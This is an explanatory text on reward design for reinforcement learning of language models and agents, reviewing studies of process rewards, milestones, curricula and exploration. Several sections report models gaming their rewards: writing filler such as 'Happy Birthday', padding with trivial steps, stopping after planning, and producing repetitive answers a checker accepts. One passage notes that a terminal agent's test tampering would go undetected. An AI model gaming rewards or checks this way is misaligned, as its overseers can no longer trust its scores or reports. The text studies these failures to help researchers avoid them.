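A language model that solves a maths problem or repairs a program is an agent like those in the earlier examples, and its actions are the words it writes and the commands it runs. It is usually rewarded only at the end. If the model almost never succeeds, then in nearly every group of answers all of them fail and get the same reward, so it learns little or nothing. Rewarding parts of the work can get learning started, but it has also caused several of the failures seen in games and gridworlds.

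### Final answers, steps and milestones

The simplest choice is an outcome reward of 1 or 0. A solution with nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth then gets the same reward as a blank page.

A *process reward model* is a second neural network that scores each step of a solution. Designers usually train it on steps that people have labeled correct or incorrect. The best-known dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 of these labels, covering 12,000 problems. Once trained, the network can score solutions to new problems whose answers nobody knows. However, it sometimes gives incorrect steps high scores, which rewards the language model for producing them.

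The third option is to reward milestones, which are specific results on the way to the goal, such as passing a test or deriving an equation that the solution needs. They resemble the checkpoints in the lock. A step can be correct without reaching a milestone. For example, writing "let x be the unknown number" is usually correct but usually makes little progress. A program can check some milestones, but others need a language model as judge, which has some of the same weaknesses as a learned score.

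### Rewarding progress along a known solution

Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, start from one complete solution to each training problem. A language model breaks it into n "reasoning points", such as "the total number of schools is x + 8". During training, a judge reads each attempt up to the end of each segment and counts the points reached so far, φ. The reward for a segment is the increase in the count:

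reward = φ(after the segment) − φ(before it)

A clever attempt might skip some of these points and would then earn less than one that works through them all. Fu and colleagues therefore count a skipped point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it. An attempt that gets the final answer earns all n points, whichever route it took.

The formula looks like potential-based shaping, except that failed attempts keep their points by design. If those points were subtracted after a failure, a learner that uses only episode totals would stay on its plateau, as in the lock. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are the same as under the outcome reward, provided some policy reaches the answer every time.

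That condition matters for hard problems. Suppose a problem has ten points. A cautious method always gets eight of them but never reaches the answer, while a bold one reaches the answer 60% of the time and otherwise gets one point. The bold method averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4 points, so the cautious method scores higher despite never reaching the answer, which is the same problem the robot with the battery had.

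The paper's main theorem concerns the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient estimate. It assumes that the model reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the point's prerequisites. For a single attempt, the ratio then scales as follows:

- With an outcome reward, it is proportional to p^(n/2), so it shrinks exponentially with the number of points.
- If the whole attempt receives one reward for the share of points reached, it is proportional to 1/√n, under some conditions on how the points depend on each other.
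- If each turn receives its own reward, it grows like √n when the points are independent and stays constant when each point depends on the one before. Under similar conditions, it never falls faster than 1/log n.

With p = 1/2 and 20 points, the first formula gives about 0.001, which matches the earlier calculation for one episode of the lock. The advantage of separate rewards is easiest to see with 20 unrelated puzzles. If the model solves the seventh puzzle well and receives a single reward of 10/20, the credit for that puzzle also depends on the model's luck on the other 19.

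In the lock, nearly all the signal would at first be about the first few choices, so a constant ratio for a chain of points doesn't mean the model learns the whole chain at once.

Fu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated task in which it took over 12 million samples to observe one success. That is about as rare as opening a lock with 23 or 24 choices by random pressing. They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on generated word problems that take 8, 16 or 24 operations to solve. Each method had 400 million tokens of training, a token being a word or part of one:

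| Reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Outcome, plus correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Outcome, plus points for the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Outcome, plus points for each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Rewarding progress on each segment did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone on the short problems, but on the longest it doubled the success rate to one in five. Rewarding the correctness of each segment did worse than the outcome reward at every length. The same model judged both, so this is some evidence that rewarding progress works better than rewarding correctness. However, the judge didn't see the earlier segments when it scored correctness, which may explain part of the difference.

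Without the outcome reward, the points raised the success rate on the longest problems to 6.3%, barely above the untrained model's. According to Fu and colleagues, the outcome reward helps the model learn to format its answer and finish within the length limit. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, also removed most of the gain, leaving the success rate at 7.1%.

Results on ordinary competition maths are mixed. A four-billion-parameter model trained with points scored 45.9% on held-out problems, compared with 44.1% for outcome rewards. It scored higher on HMMT 2025 (37.9% against 35.4%) but lower on AIME 2025 (53.5% against 56.0%).

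The method looks more useful on problems that the model can't solve at all. The researchers selected problems on which the model had failed in all 16 attempts. About 0.2% of attempts were usable for training with outcome rewards, compared with about 95% with points. The model trained with points also did better than one trained with the best alternative method, which gives the model part of the solution as a hint.

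In this experiment, models trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens unexpectedly did better than models trained with a limit of 8,192, when both had 16,384 tokens in the test. The researchers think the longer limit was barely long enough for a complete solution, so the model learned to guess an answer early and stop. With the shorter limit, it never reached the answer and could earn reward only by making progress.

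### Paying for passed tests

Awarding points by comparing work with a reference solution requires a judge. If the task is to get a computer into a certain state, a program can check the result instead.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a model with 122 billion parameters to work in a Linux terminal, the text window in which people type commands. A typical task is to search hundreds of saved versions of a program for the one that introduced a fault, repair it and prove that the repair works. The model can take more than 300 turns. Afterwards, a hidden program runs a series of checks, and the reward is

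r = (number of checks passed)/20

The reward arrives once, at the end, just as an outcome reward does, but it can give two failed attempts different scores. A separate critic network has to assign credit to individual turns.

To calculate the reward, Yang and colleagues divide the number of checks passed by 20 rather than by the number of checks in the task. Passing 10 of 20 checks therefore earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1, although both are half the task. They designed harder tasks to have more checks and intended each check to represent roughly the same amount of work. Twenty is near the 90th percentile of checks per task, and the median is four.

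This reward includes no bonus for finishing the task, so a plan that never finishes can score higher than one that usually does. On a task with four checks, a plan that always passes exactly three scores 0.15. A plan that passes all four 70% of the time, and none otherwise, averages 0.14.

The model completed 49.4% of the 89 tasks in the Terminal-Bench 2.1 benchmark before reinforcement learning and 64.0% afterwards. On a harder set of 100 tasks, its completion rate rose from 28.3% to 38.0%. The 64.0% is the best score among the checkpoints that the researchers evaluated on the same 89 tasks, so it probably overstates the model's ability a little. Most checkpoints between steps 20 and 60 scored between 55% and 57%.

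It is unclear how much of this gain came from rewarding individual checks. An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward reached only 47.2%, but it used different tasks, a different starting model and a less well-prepared critic. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no matched comparison. The learning algorithm clearly mattered too. With the same tasks and the same reward per check, GRPO was at 51.7% after ten steps, while the main run, which used PPO, was at 56.2%.

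Their system also loses some of the partial credit it was designed to collect, because it saves time by starting more attempts than it needs and cancelling the slowest. In one step, it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts. The slow attempts tend to come from the hardest tasks, where credit for partial progress should be most useful.

### Subgoals for web agents

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) trained language models to carry out tasks on websites. For the request "check my to-do list on GitLab and open the first item", the subgoals are to log in, find the list, review it and open the item. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, writes the subgoals and judges whether the agent has reached them.

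The subgoals are a fairly good guide to success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded at the task. But only 60% of successful attempts completed every subgoal, because the agents sometimes found another route. A bonus for each subgoal would therefore favour one way of doing the task over others that work just as well.

Wang and colleagues soften this by training a network to estimate progress, P, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training targets rise smoothly between subgoals. If a successful attempt reaches the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, the target for step 3 is 0.5. The extra reward for each action is then a constant times the change in estimated progress:

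F = α [P(s′) − P(s)]

An agent that goes back and forth between two pages earns no net reward, as with potential-based shaping. That method's guarantee doesn't carry over exactly, because the formula leaves out the discount factor and the network keeps changing during training. The paper acknowledges this in one place but elsewhere describes the final goal as fully protected.

On 165 test tasks, the success rate of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model, rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Most of that rise came from imitation, as training on demonstrations alone brought the model to 30.9%. Reinforcement learning without the subgoal reward raised it to about 35%, so the subgoals account for about eight percentage points. This is still a sizeable effect, and it comes from the most direct comparison in the three studies. The main results are averaged over five runs.

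### When thinking pays better than solving

Process reward models have a longer record of failure. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to reward three Qwen models learning competition maths. In standard reinforcement learning, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores.

One of their examples shows what goes wrong. A model wrote a nine-step answer about rotating a complex number. The first three steps described what to do, and the other six tried to do it and made mistakes:

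| Step | Score | Sum of this and later scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 |

Without a baseline, an update on this answer makes planning more likely and solving less likely. Even the fourth step becomes less likely, although the scorer rated it highly. Planning is safe because a plan contains little that can be wrong. If the model had stopped after the third step, it would have earned 2.71 instead of 2.54.

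Training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, even in a run that also used some outcome rewards. By step 80, the model's average over five maths tests was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

The researchers replaced the sum with the minimum. If w is the worst step in an answer of n steps, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and 0 for later steps

In the example, the worst score is −0.70 at step 7, so steps 1 to 7 all receive −0.70 and the planning steps no longer gain from a wrong answer. In practice, the method uses a smooth version that multiplies each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T). With the paper's setting of T = 0.1, step 7 gets about 82% of the weight.

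This change made the process reward model useful. Training with it reached the same accuracy as outcome rewards on one of the maths tests in about 30% of the steps. The main model's final average was 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for outcome rewards. A third version, which used process scores for every problem and known answers for a tenth of them, averaged 53.3%.

Most of that last gain comes from one test, AMC 2023, where the combined version scored 82.5% and the other two 60.0%. On the remaining four tests, the averages are nearly equal, at 46.0%, 45.4% and 45.3%. The combined version also came first by two to three points with both of the other starting models, so it probably helps somewhat.

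### Answers that shrink

Using the minimum delayed exploitation of the process reward model but didn't end it. In every run that relied on process scores alone, the language model eventually found another way to score well without solving the problem. In the main run, this happened at about training step 270, when it began to write irrelevant remarks such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each solution step without access to what follows, and it doesn't treat "Thank you" as an error.

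Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the scorer. The minimum probably contributes too, because another step can lower it but never raise it. A model that might make a mistake does best to stop while all its scores are high.

They also saw answers collapse into one very long step, for a different reason. To reduce noise, they used a baseline, the average step score of the other answers. One version subtracted it once for every step. If the average is 0.1, an answer with two steps loses 0.2 and an answer with ten steps loses 1.0, even if both had the same total score. The model therefore learned to use a single step. Subtracting the baseline once per token instead solved this problem.

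The failure can also occur with scorers trained without human labels. In May 2026 work on unsupervised process reward models, language models learned to write one correct step and leave the problem unfinished.

### Averages and padding

An average removes the advantage of having many steps, but a model can still raise its average by diluting its mistakes. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, considered a reward of this kind among several others:

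r = 0.4 × (correct steps)/(all steps) + 0.6 × (overall verdict, 0 or 1)

Suppose 15 of a solution's 19 steps are correct and the verdict is 0. Its reward is 0.4 × 15/19, or 0.316. If the model adds 20 trivially correct steps, such as restatements of earlier results, the reward rises to 0.4 × 35/39, or 0.359.

The difference is small, but GRPO can amplify it. When every answer in a group fails, the verdicts are all equal and only the averages differ. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes these small differences as large as those in any other group, so on the hardest problems the model may learn mostly from the padding.

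Rahman and colleagues report their best result with a reward that doesn't use an average. Their scorer checks each step in writing, but the model receives only the final verdict. A model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six maths tests, compared with 43.9% for one trained on the known answers. A scorer that marked the steps without explaining its judgments gave 44.1%. The gain therefore seems to come from more careful judging. It can't come from more frequent rewards, because the model still receives a single number at the end, as it would with an ordinary outcome reward.

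### What each remedy fixes

The nine-step answer can serve to compare the rules. The table shows the total score for the full attempt, for the same attempt with five harmless steps added (each scoring 0.9), and for the three planning steps alone:

| Rule | Full attempt | With padding | Planning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.54 | 7.04 | 2.71 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.75 |
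| Penalties for scores below 0 only | −1.77 | −1.77 | 0 |

With either the minimum or the penalties, a model can't raise its score by padding. But under all four rules, a response that only plans scores higher than an attempt with mistakes. No way of combining these scores makes a model finish the problem, because they rate only the steps it has written.

An outcome reward can supply the missing incentive, but only if the model succeeds often enough. Suppose that under the minimum rule a correct answer earns an extra 1, that all the steps of a successful attempt score at least 0.75, and that a failed attempt has a minimum of −0.70. Then solving pays better than planning if

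1.75q − 0.70(1 − q) > 0.75, which gives q > 0.59

where q is the chance of success. On problems that the model solves less often than this, stopping early still earns more. A smaller weight on the process scores would lower the threshold.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ways to stop a model from earning more reward just by writing more good steps. The first penalises only clear errors and gives good steps no extra reward. The second bases the reward on differences between the scores of successive steps. Most of the terms then cancel, as in potential-based shaping, so the total no longer grows with the number of steps.

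Rewarding differences between scores also encourages the model to finish if the scores measure progress. A progress score is low after the plan, so a model that stops there gives up the rest of the reward. Differences in correctness may not have this effect, because a correctness score can be as high after the plan as at the end of the solution. Fu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues use differences in progress. This is probably the best justified of the remedies, but it requires a reference solution or a list of subgoals for every task, while a process reward model needs only the problem.

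A designer can also fade out the process reward. In an October 2026 study of video-editing agents, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. After that, the agent trains on the outcome reward alone, so exploiting the process scores no longer increases its reward. Sun and colleagues did something similar with their robot-sorting puzzles when they switched the reward back from the share of tests passed to pass or fail.

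If fading comes too early, the model still fails nearly always and returns to its plateau, but if it comes too late, the outcome reward has to undo a wrong habit the model has already learned. The decline in the video-editing study began at about the update when the fade was complete, so a designer without an earlier run for comparison might easily have missed the right time. Recording the outcome reward helps even when training doesn't use it. Cheng and colleagues did this and saw the failure at step 270, while the process scores were still improving.

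### DeepSeek's objections

In early 2025, DeepSeek published a report on DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason largely from outcome rewards. As Cheng and colleagues note, the report lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt. DeepSeek gave three reasons. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the training process.

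The first objection now looks less serious. Fu and colleagues simply cut each attempt into chunks of a fixed length. On the longest word problems, this gave 19.1%, compared with 14.8% when each attempt was divided into quarters.

The second has weakened too. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step, without using human labels or known answers. They then marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the votes. The votes matched the researchers' marks on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The remaining disagreements still matter, because training can push a model toward wrong steps that the votes accept.

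Later work mostly supports DeepSeek on reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues got a couple of hundred steps of useful training with the minimum rule, and more when they added a small share of known answers. They still concluded that hacking is inevitable when the process scores are the only reward.

### Are checkable milestones harder to game?

A process reward model scores any text, even "Happy Birthday", and some of those scores will be undeserved. A test for a repaired program passes only if the program is there. A model can still pass the test in a way nobody intended, as the robot arm did with its Lego block, but it usually has fewer ways to exploit a test than a process reward model.

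In practice, the checks themselves need a lot of review. When Yang and colleagues had a language model review 15,000 terminal tasks, it accepted only 5,902 at the first pass, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847. The researchers then had to rewrite the instructions of 6,875 tasks. Reasons for rejection included tests that required something the instructions hadn't mentioned, tests whose contents had leaked to the agent, and tests too weak to show that the task was done.

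Rewarding each check may also have changed how the models worked. In experiments with a smaller, 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew out of control, apparently because longer attempts passed more checks. One length penalty meant to prevent this was followed by growth beyond 50 turns. In the main run, the average rose from about 10 to 21 turns and then levelled off. On the benchmark, the final model used 94 turns on average, three times as many as before reinforcement learning.

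A model can exploit even a check on the final answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined known answers with a double weight on the process scores, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five steps. The researchers tried giving these answers a reward of 0, but the model then produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

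No study here trains the same model on the same tasks with both kinds of reward and counts the exploits. Fu and colleagues come closest, but they measured success rates instead of exploits. A language model judged the milestones in their less artificial tasks and in the web experiments, so the main evidence on program-checked milestones at scale comes from the terminal agents. Yang and colleagues report no tampering with the tests, but the agent controls the environment where the tests run, and nothing in the system would detect tampering.

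## Can a plateau be crossed without a permanent subgoal reward?

A learner on a plateau mainly needs help reaching its first few successes, because after that the task reward can usually guide it. So the designer may be able to remove a subgoal reward before it does harm, or help in another way, such as by providing an easier version of the task. These alternatives also require knowledge or control that the designer may not have, and they can fail in their own ways.

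### Advice that fades

In classic control tasks, as in the video-editing study, a designer can fade out the extra reward. Behboudian and colleagues call their version *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, or PIES. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q for the future task reward and A for the future advice, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) + ξA(s,a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes. The advice is never part of Q, so it doesn't distort the agent's estimates of the task reward.

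On a 2 × 2 grid, the agent still learned the best route when the researchers gave it advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. With good advice, PIES learned faster than an agent without advice on the 20 × 20 grid and the pole-balancing task. However, the researchers chose C according to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they used 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. A designer can't do this without knowing how good the advice is.

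Even perfect advice can fail if it fades too early. Suppose the advice in the lock is to collect the checkpoint bonuses, which lets a Q-learner open the lock after about 220 episodes on average. If C is 50, the advice will probably disappear before the first success. The task estimates will then all still be zero, and the agent will go back to pressing at random.

### A helper that learns from the bonuses

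*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) trains a separate helper agent on the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from the task reward. At first the helper chooses 95% of the actions, and the main agent gradually takes over. Both agents learn from the same episodes.

They tested this in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, on three tasks: attacking the enemy, producing combat units and defeating an opponent that acts partly at random. The task reward was 1 per attack, 1 per combat unit, and 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. In the combat unit task, the helper earned 7 per combat unit, plus 1 for each building and for each resource it harvested or delivered.

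In some versions, the agents skipped updates from batches in which they had earned no reward. The table shows the average task reward over ten runs:

| Training method | Attack | Produce units | Defeat opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Helper, short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Helper, short handover, skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
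| Helper, long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Helper, long handover, skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

The agent trained on the shaped reward produced units only after it had harvested all the resources. With a short handover and skipping, the main agent learned to harvest and produce units at the same time, which is safer if the enemy attacks early. With a long handover and skipping, the main agent continued to harvest first, as the helper had, even though it had never received a reward for harvesting.

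The short handover failed on the hardest task, where the main agent needed more time with the helper. The designer therefore has to balance the risk of giving too little help against the risk of passing on too much of the helper's bias. Results also varied widely between runs, and skipping helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Rewards in tiers

An extra reward can also stay in place permanently if its sizes rule out profitable loops. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Tiered Reward*, sort all states into k tiers, from worst to best, and give every state in tier i the same reward rᵢ. The rewards must satisfy

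r₁ < r₂/(1 − γ) < r₃/(1 − γ)² < … < rₖ/(1 − γ)ᵏ⁻¹ ≤ 0

Receiving reward r at every step forever gives a return of r/(1 − γ), so a single step in one tier carries a larger penalty than staying forever in the tier above. No reward is positive, so the agent can't gain by looping through the same states.

For three tiers (obstacles, ordinary states and goals), Zhou and colleagues prove that the best policy is *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other policy reaches goals sooner or more often without also hitting obstacles sooner or more often. Ranking the states correctly is not enough to ensure this. They drew 1,000 random rewards for a small grid, all ranking lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. For 90.5% of them, the best policy was not Pareto-optimal. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that experts who ranked states often chose faulty rewards.

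In the lock, the tiers could be failure, the four stretches between checkpoints, and the open lock. With γ = 0.99, one valid set of rewards is 0 for opening the lock, about −10.1 million for a wrong press, and −0.1, −10.1, −1,010.1 and −101,010.1 per step in the four stretches, from last to first. A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero would never repeat a mistake and would open the lock by episode 21. These rewards make failure the worst outcome, unlike the simpler penalty of −1 per press, which made immediate failure the best policy.

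In the gridworld with numbered flags, Q-learning was faster with tiered rewards than with a penalty of −1 per step or with potential-based shaping. However, the shaping used the tiered reward as its potential, and the tiered reward is a poor estimate of a state's value. PPO also did best with tiered rewards on three MiniGrid tasks.

The enormous range of rewards is a problem for neural networks. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 0, which made the best tiers almost indistinguishable. In a grid with four rooms, adding tiers beyond the fifth made learning worse.

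A wrong ranking can also produce a best policy that never reaches the goal. Suppose the designer uses straight-line distance to define the tiers for the robot that stands against a wall 3 metres from its goal. The route around the wall passes through lower tiers, and one step in a lower tier brings a larger penalty than standing at the wall forever, so the best policy is to stay at the wall.

### Easier starts and easier targets

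A curriculum changes the task instead of the reward. If training in the lock starts at the last choice and moves back one choice at a time, the agent needs about two episodes to find each correct press, or about 40 in total. This requires the designer to be able to start the agent at choice 20 before the agent has learned to reach it.

In a video game, a recording of a human player can supply the starting points. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) started an agent near the end of one recorded game and gradually moved the start back. The agent learned from the game's own score and reached 74,500 points. The method requires a good recording and a game that can resume from any saved moment.

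Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, analysed mathematically when a curriculum is worth using. In their model, the agent chooses one number per episode and has to match a target. A dense reward indicates how far any choice is from the target, while a sparse reward is noticeable only for choices near it.

With the dense reward, the learning time grows only with the logarithm of the agent's initial distance from the target, so a curriculum hardly helps. With the sparse reward, in the simplest version of the model, the time grows roughly as

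e^(d²/2)/d²

where d is the initial distance divided by the effective width of the target. Starting six widths away instead of three makes learning take roughly 100,000 times as long. The effective width includes the randomness of the agent's choices, so a more exploratory agent faces a wider target.

The researchers also added a penalty for effort, which grows as the chosen number moves away from zero. This penalty can create two locally best policies, one near the target and one near zero, and they call the latter "quitting". An agent that starts near zero may never move away from it.

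A good curriculum starts with a target wide enough that quitting isn't stable, then narrows it as the agent improves. In the simplest version of the model, quitting and reaching the target can both be stable only if the effective width is below about 0.38 times the target's distance from zero. If the target narrows before the agent gets close enough, the agent quits.

The model supports using curricula for sparse rewards, but it is very simple. The agent takes a single action per episode and has no value function, though Vastola and colleagues expect that adding one would ease some of the difficulty. The theory also describes learning on average, while a real learner has to estimate its updates from samples.

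### Problems a language model never solves

Language models get stuck in the same way when all their answers to a problem fail. *What Broke & Why* describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. It recommends using an easier task with a curriculum and checking before training that the model's answers don't all receive the same reward.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this remedy on a path-finding puzzle. The model is given a list of connections that form a star with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must output the path from the centre to the tip of a specified branch. A model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved the puzzle, and its success rate stayed at zero under four training methods, including two that reward individual steps. Those two reward a step according to how much it changes the chance of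 success, so when every continuation fails, every step gets zero reward.

The researchers also tried judging the steps with stronger models that could sometimes solve the puzzle. About half the steps then received a nonzero score, but the success rate stayed at zero and the model being trained often ended up repeating characters. Dense feedback evidently isn't enough if its source is poorly matched to the learner.

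When half of the training puzzles were stars with five branches of five nodes, ordinary training with outcome rewards reached about 85% on the large puzzle. Other easy puzzles didn't help. When the easy puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then answer. When their branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

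Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, had less success with easy mathematics problems. Adding them to training raised the number of hard problems solved at first, but the gains soon levelled off below those from training on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to interference between tasks, as described by Schaul and colleagues. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning considerably. The two studies are compatible if an easier problem helps only when it teaches a skill that the hard one needs.

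Their own method gives the model the beginning of a human solution. They selected problems that a four-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, and looked for the shortest opening that let it succeed at least once. Training used equal numbers of problems with and without the opening. The model trained only to continue from the human text, not to reproduce it.

The lock shows why this can work. If a hint supplies the first ten presses, the agent finds the other ten after 1,024 episodes on average. Once it has learned them, it needs another 1,024 to find the first ten without the hint. The total of 2,048 is the same as with a checkpoint halfway, but the reward hasn't changed. *QuestA* (2025), which also adds partial solutions to maths questions, proves that under certain assumptions, finding a solution with a hint takes roughly the square root of the number of attempts needed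 without one.

POPE solved 10% more of a set of hard training problems. On the competition tests AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, it scored up to 58% with one attempt per problem and 83% with 16, compared with 48% and 77% before training. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably have produced part of that gain.

Learning to solve problems with hints doesn't automatically transfer to problems without them. In the lock, choice 11 looks the same whether the agent reached it alone or with help, but a language model sees the hint in its text. When Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat or rephrase the hint, it did better on problems with hints but worse on those without. They think restating the human steps helps the model learn to produce them itself.

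Other results give further reason to separate success with a hint from success without one:

- *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 maths problems that a model always failed and added help drawn from stronger models' solutions. Average accuracy rose from 0% to 46.9%, and the model solved 78 of the problems at least once. The help was still in the prompt during the test, so these figures measure how useful it could be for training, not what the model had learned.
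- *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for images and text that failed all four attempts on 25.56% of about 8,000 training problems. Longer hints lowered this share. Training with hints raised the average on a group of public tests only from 79.41 to 80.13.
- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) measured how strongly correct solutions to physics problems depended on a hint. The dependence was so strong that its formula guarantees a success rate without the hint of only about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which is no guarantee at all. It also trained a model to open each solution with questions about the problem's set-up. The model learned to ask them 99.5% of the time, but solved only 2.0% of problems when it did.

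### Bonuses for novelty

Hints and curricula require someone who already knows part of the solution. A novelty bonus requires much less knowledge, because it rewards the agent for reaching any state it has rarely visited. A simple version adds a reward of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the current state. In the lock, this acts like a checkpoint bonus after every choice, except that the bonus shrinks automatically with repeated visits.

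Counting visits doesn't work when almost every screen image is slightly different. Random network distillation (RND) uses two neural networks instead. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to predict the first one's output. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar images and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as the bonus. RND reached its 11,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge with this bonus.

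A novelty bonus is still an extra reward, so the agent may get the most reward by doing something other than the task. The standard example is a television that shows random pictures. Suppose it has 10,000 pictures and the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen a picture or visited a state. After a million views, the agent has seen each picture about 100 times, so another view still gives a bonus of about 0.1. A state of the lock that it has visited a million times gives a bonus of only 0.001.

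In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2019), Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. The agent earned a bonus whenever it failed to predict what it would see next, and the television drastically slowed its learning. RND is less vulnerable because it doesn't try to predict the next image, but a supply of truly new pictures would distract it too. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND agents sometimes kept passing close to a deadly moving skull, probably because such moments remained rare in their experience.

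### Returning before exploring

An agent that explores by taking random actions may also fail to get back to the places worth exploring. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet et al., 2019) separates returning from exploring. The algorithm keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, grouping similar screens together. It picks a promising one, restores the game to that exact moment, explores from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. Afterwards, a neural network learns to reproduce the best routes reliably.

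Suppose that on each try at the lock, the algorithm picks a stored position at random and makes one random press. With k positions in the archive, it takes 2k tries on average to find the next one, so it opens the lock after an average of 2 + 4 + … + 40 = 420 tries. A random walk in the corridor needs exactly the same number, because a wrong press in the lock no longer loses progress when the algorithm can restore a saved position.

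Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. With added information such as the current room and the number of keys, it averaged more than 650,000, and its best run reached nearly 18 million, far above the human record. These scores aren't directly comparable with RND's, because RND had to start from the beginning after every death. A later version of Go-Explore used a learned policy to return to stored situations, so it can be used where saved games aren't available. Go-Explore still depends on how it groups states. If each picture on the television counted as a new situation, the archive would fill with worthless entries.

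### Treating failures as successes at another goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, found a way to learn from failures without any new bonus. Their agent's policy takes the goal as an input, together with the state. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent tries to reach a goal, such as pushing a puck to point A, but the puck stops at point B.
2. The program stores the episode with goal A, where it counts as a failure.
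3. It stores the same states and actions again with goal B and recalculates the rewards. This copy counts as a success.
4. A learner that can use old experience, such as DQN, trains on both copies.

In one test, the agent had to set a row of switches to a target pattern by flipping one at a time. DQN alone learned this only for rows of up to 13 switches, but with relabelling it learned rows of 50. A simulated robot arm using relabelling also learned to push, slide and lift objects when rewarded only for success. When given shaped rewards based on distance to the target instead, the arm learned none of the three tasks, with or without relabelling.

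Relabelling suits tasks where learning to reach one goal helps the agent reach others. If an agent makes three correct presses in the lock, relabelling counts the episode as a success at reaching choice 4. This helps the agent open the lock only if its neural network generalizes from that goal to the more distant one. In the version that accepts all 20 presses before responding, nearly every episode ends in the same rejection, so relabelling teaches the agent only how to reach that outcome.

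Relabelling can also make an agent mistake luck for skill. If a button leads at random to a red or a blue room, relabelling counts every arrival in the red room as a success at reaching it. An arrival in the blue room counts as a failure only when the red room was the original goal, so the agent overestimates how often the button leads to the red room.

A method for language agents from March 2026 also looks back from the end of an episode, but for a different purpose. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add the successful outcome to the model's prompt and ask how probable each of its earlier actions now looks. An action's credit is

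(its probability in hindsight)/(the average for all actions in the episode) × return

The method combines this credit with GRPO's usual comparison between whole attempts. Compared with GRPO, it raised the success rate of a seven-billion-parameter model from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

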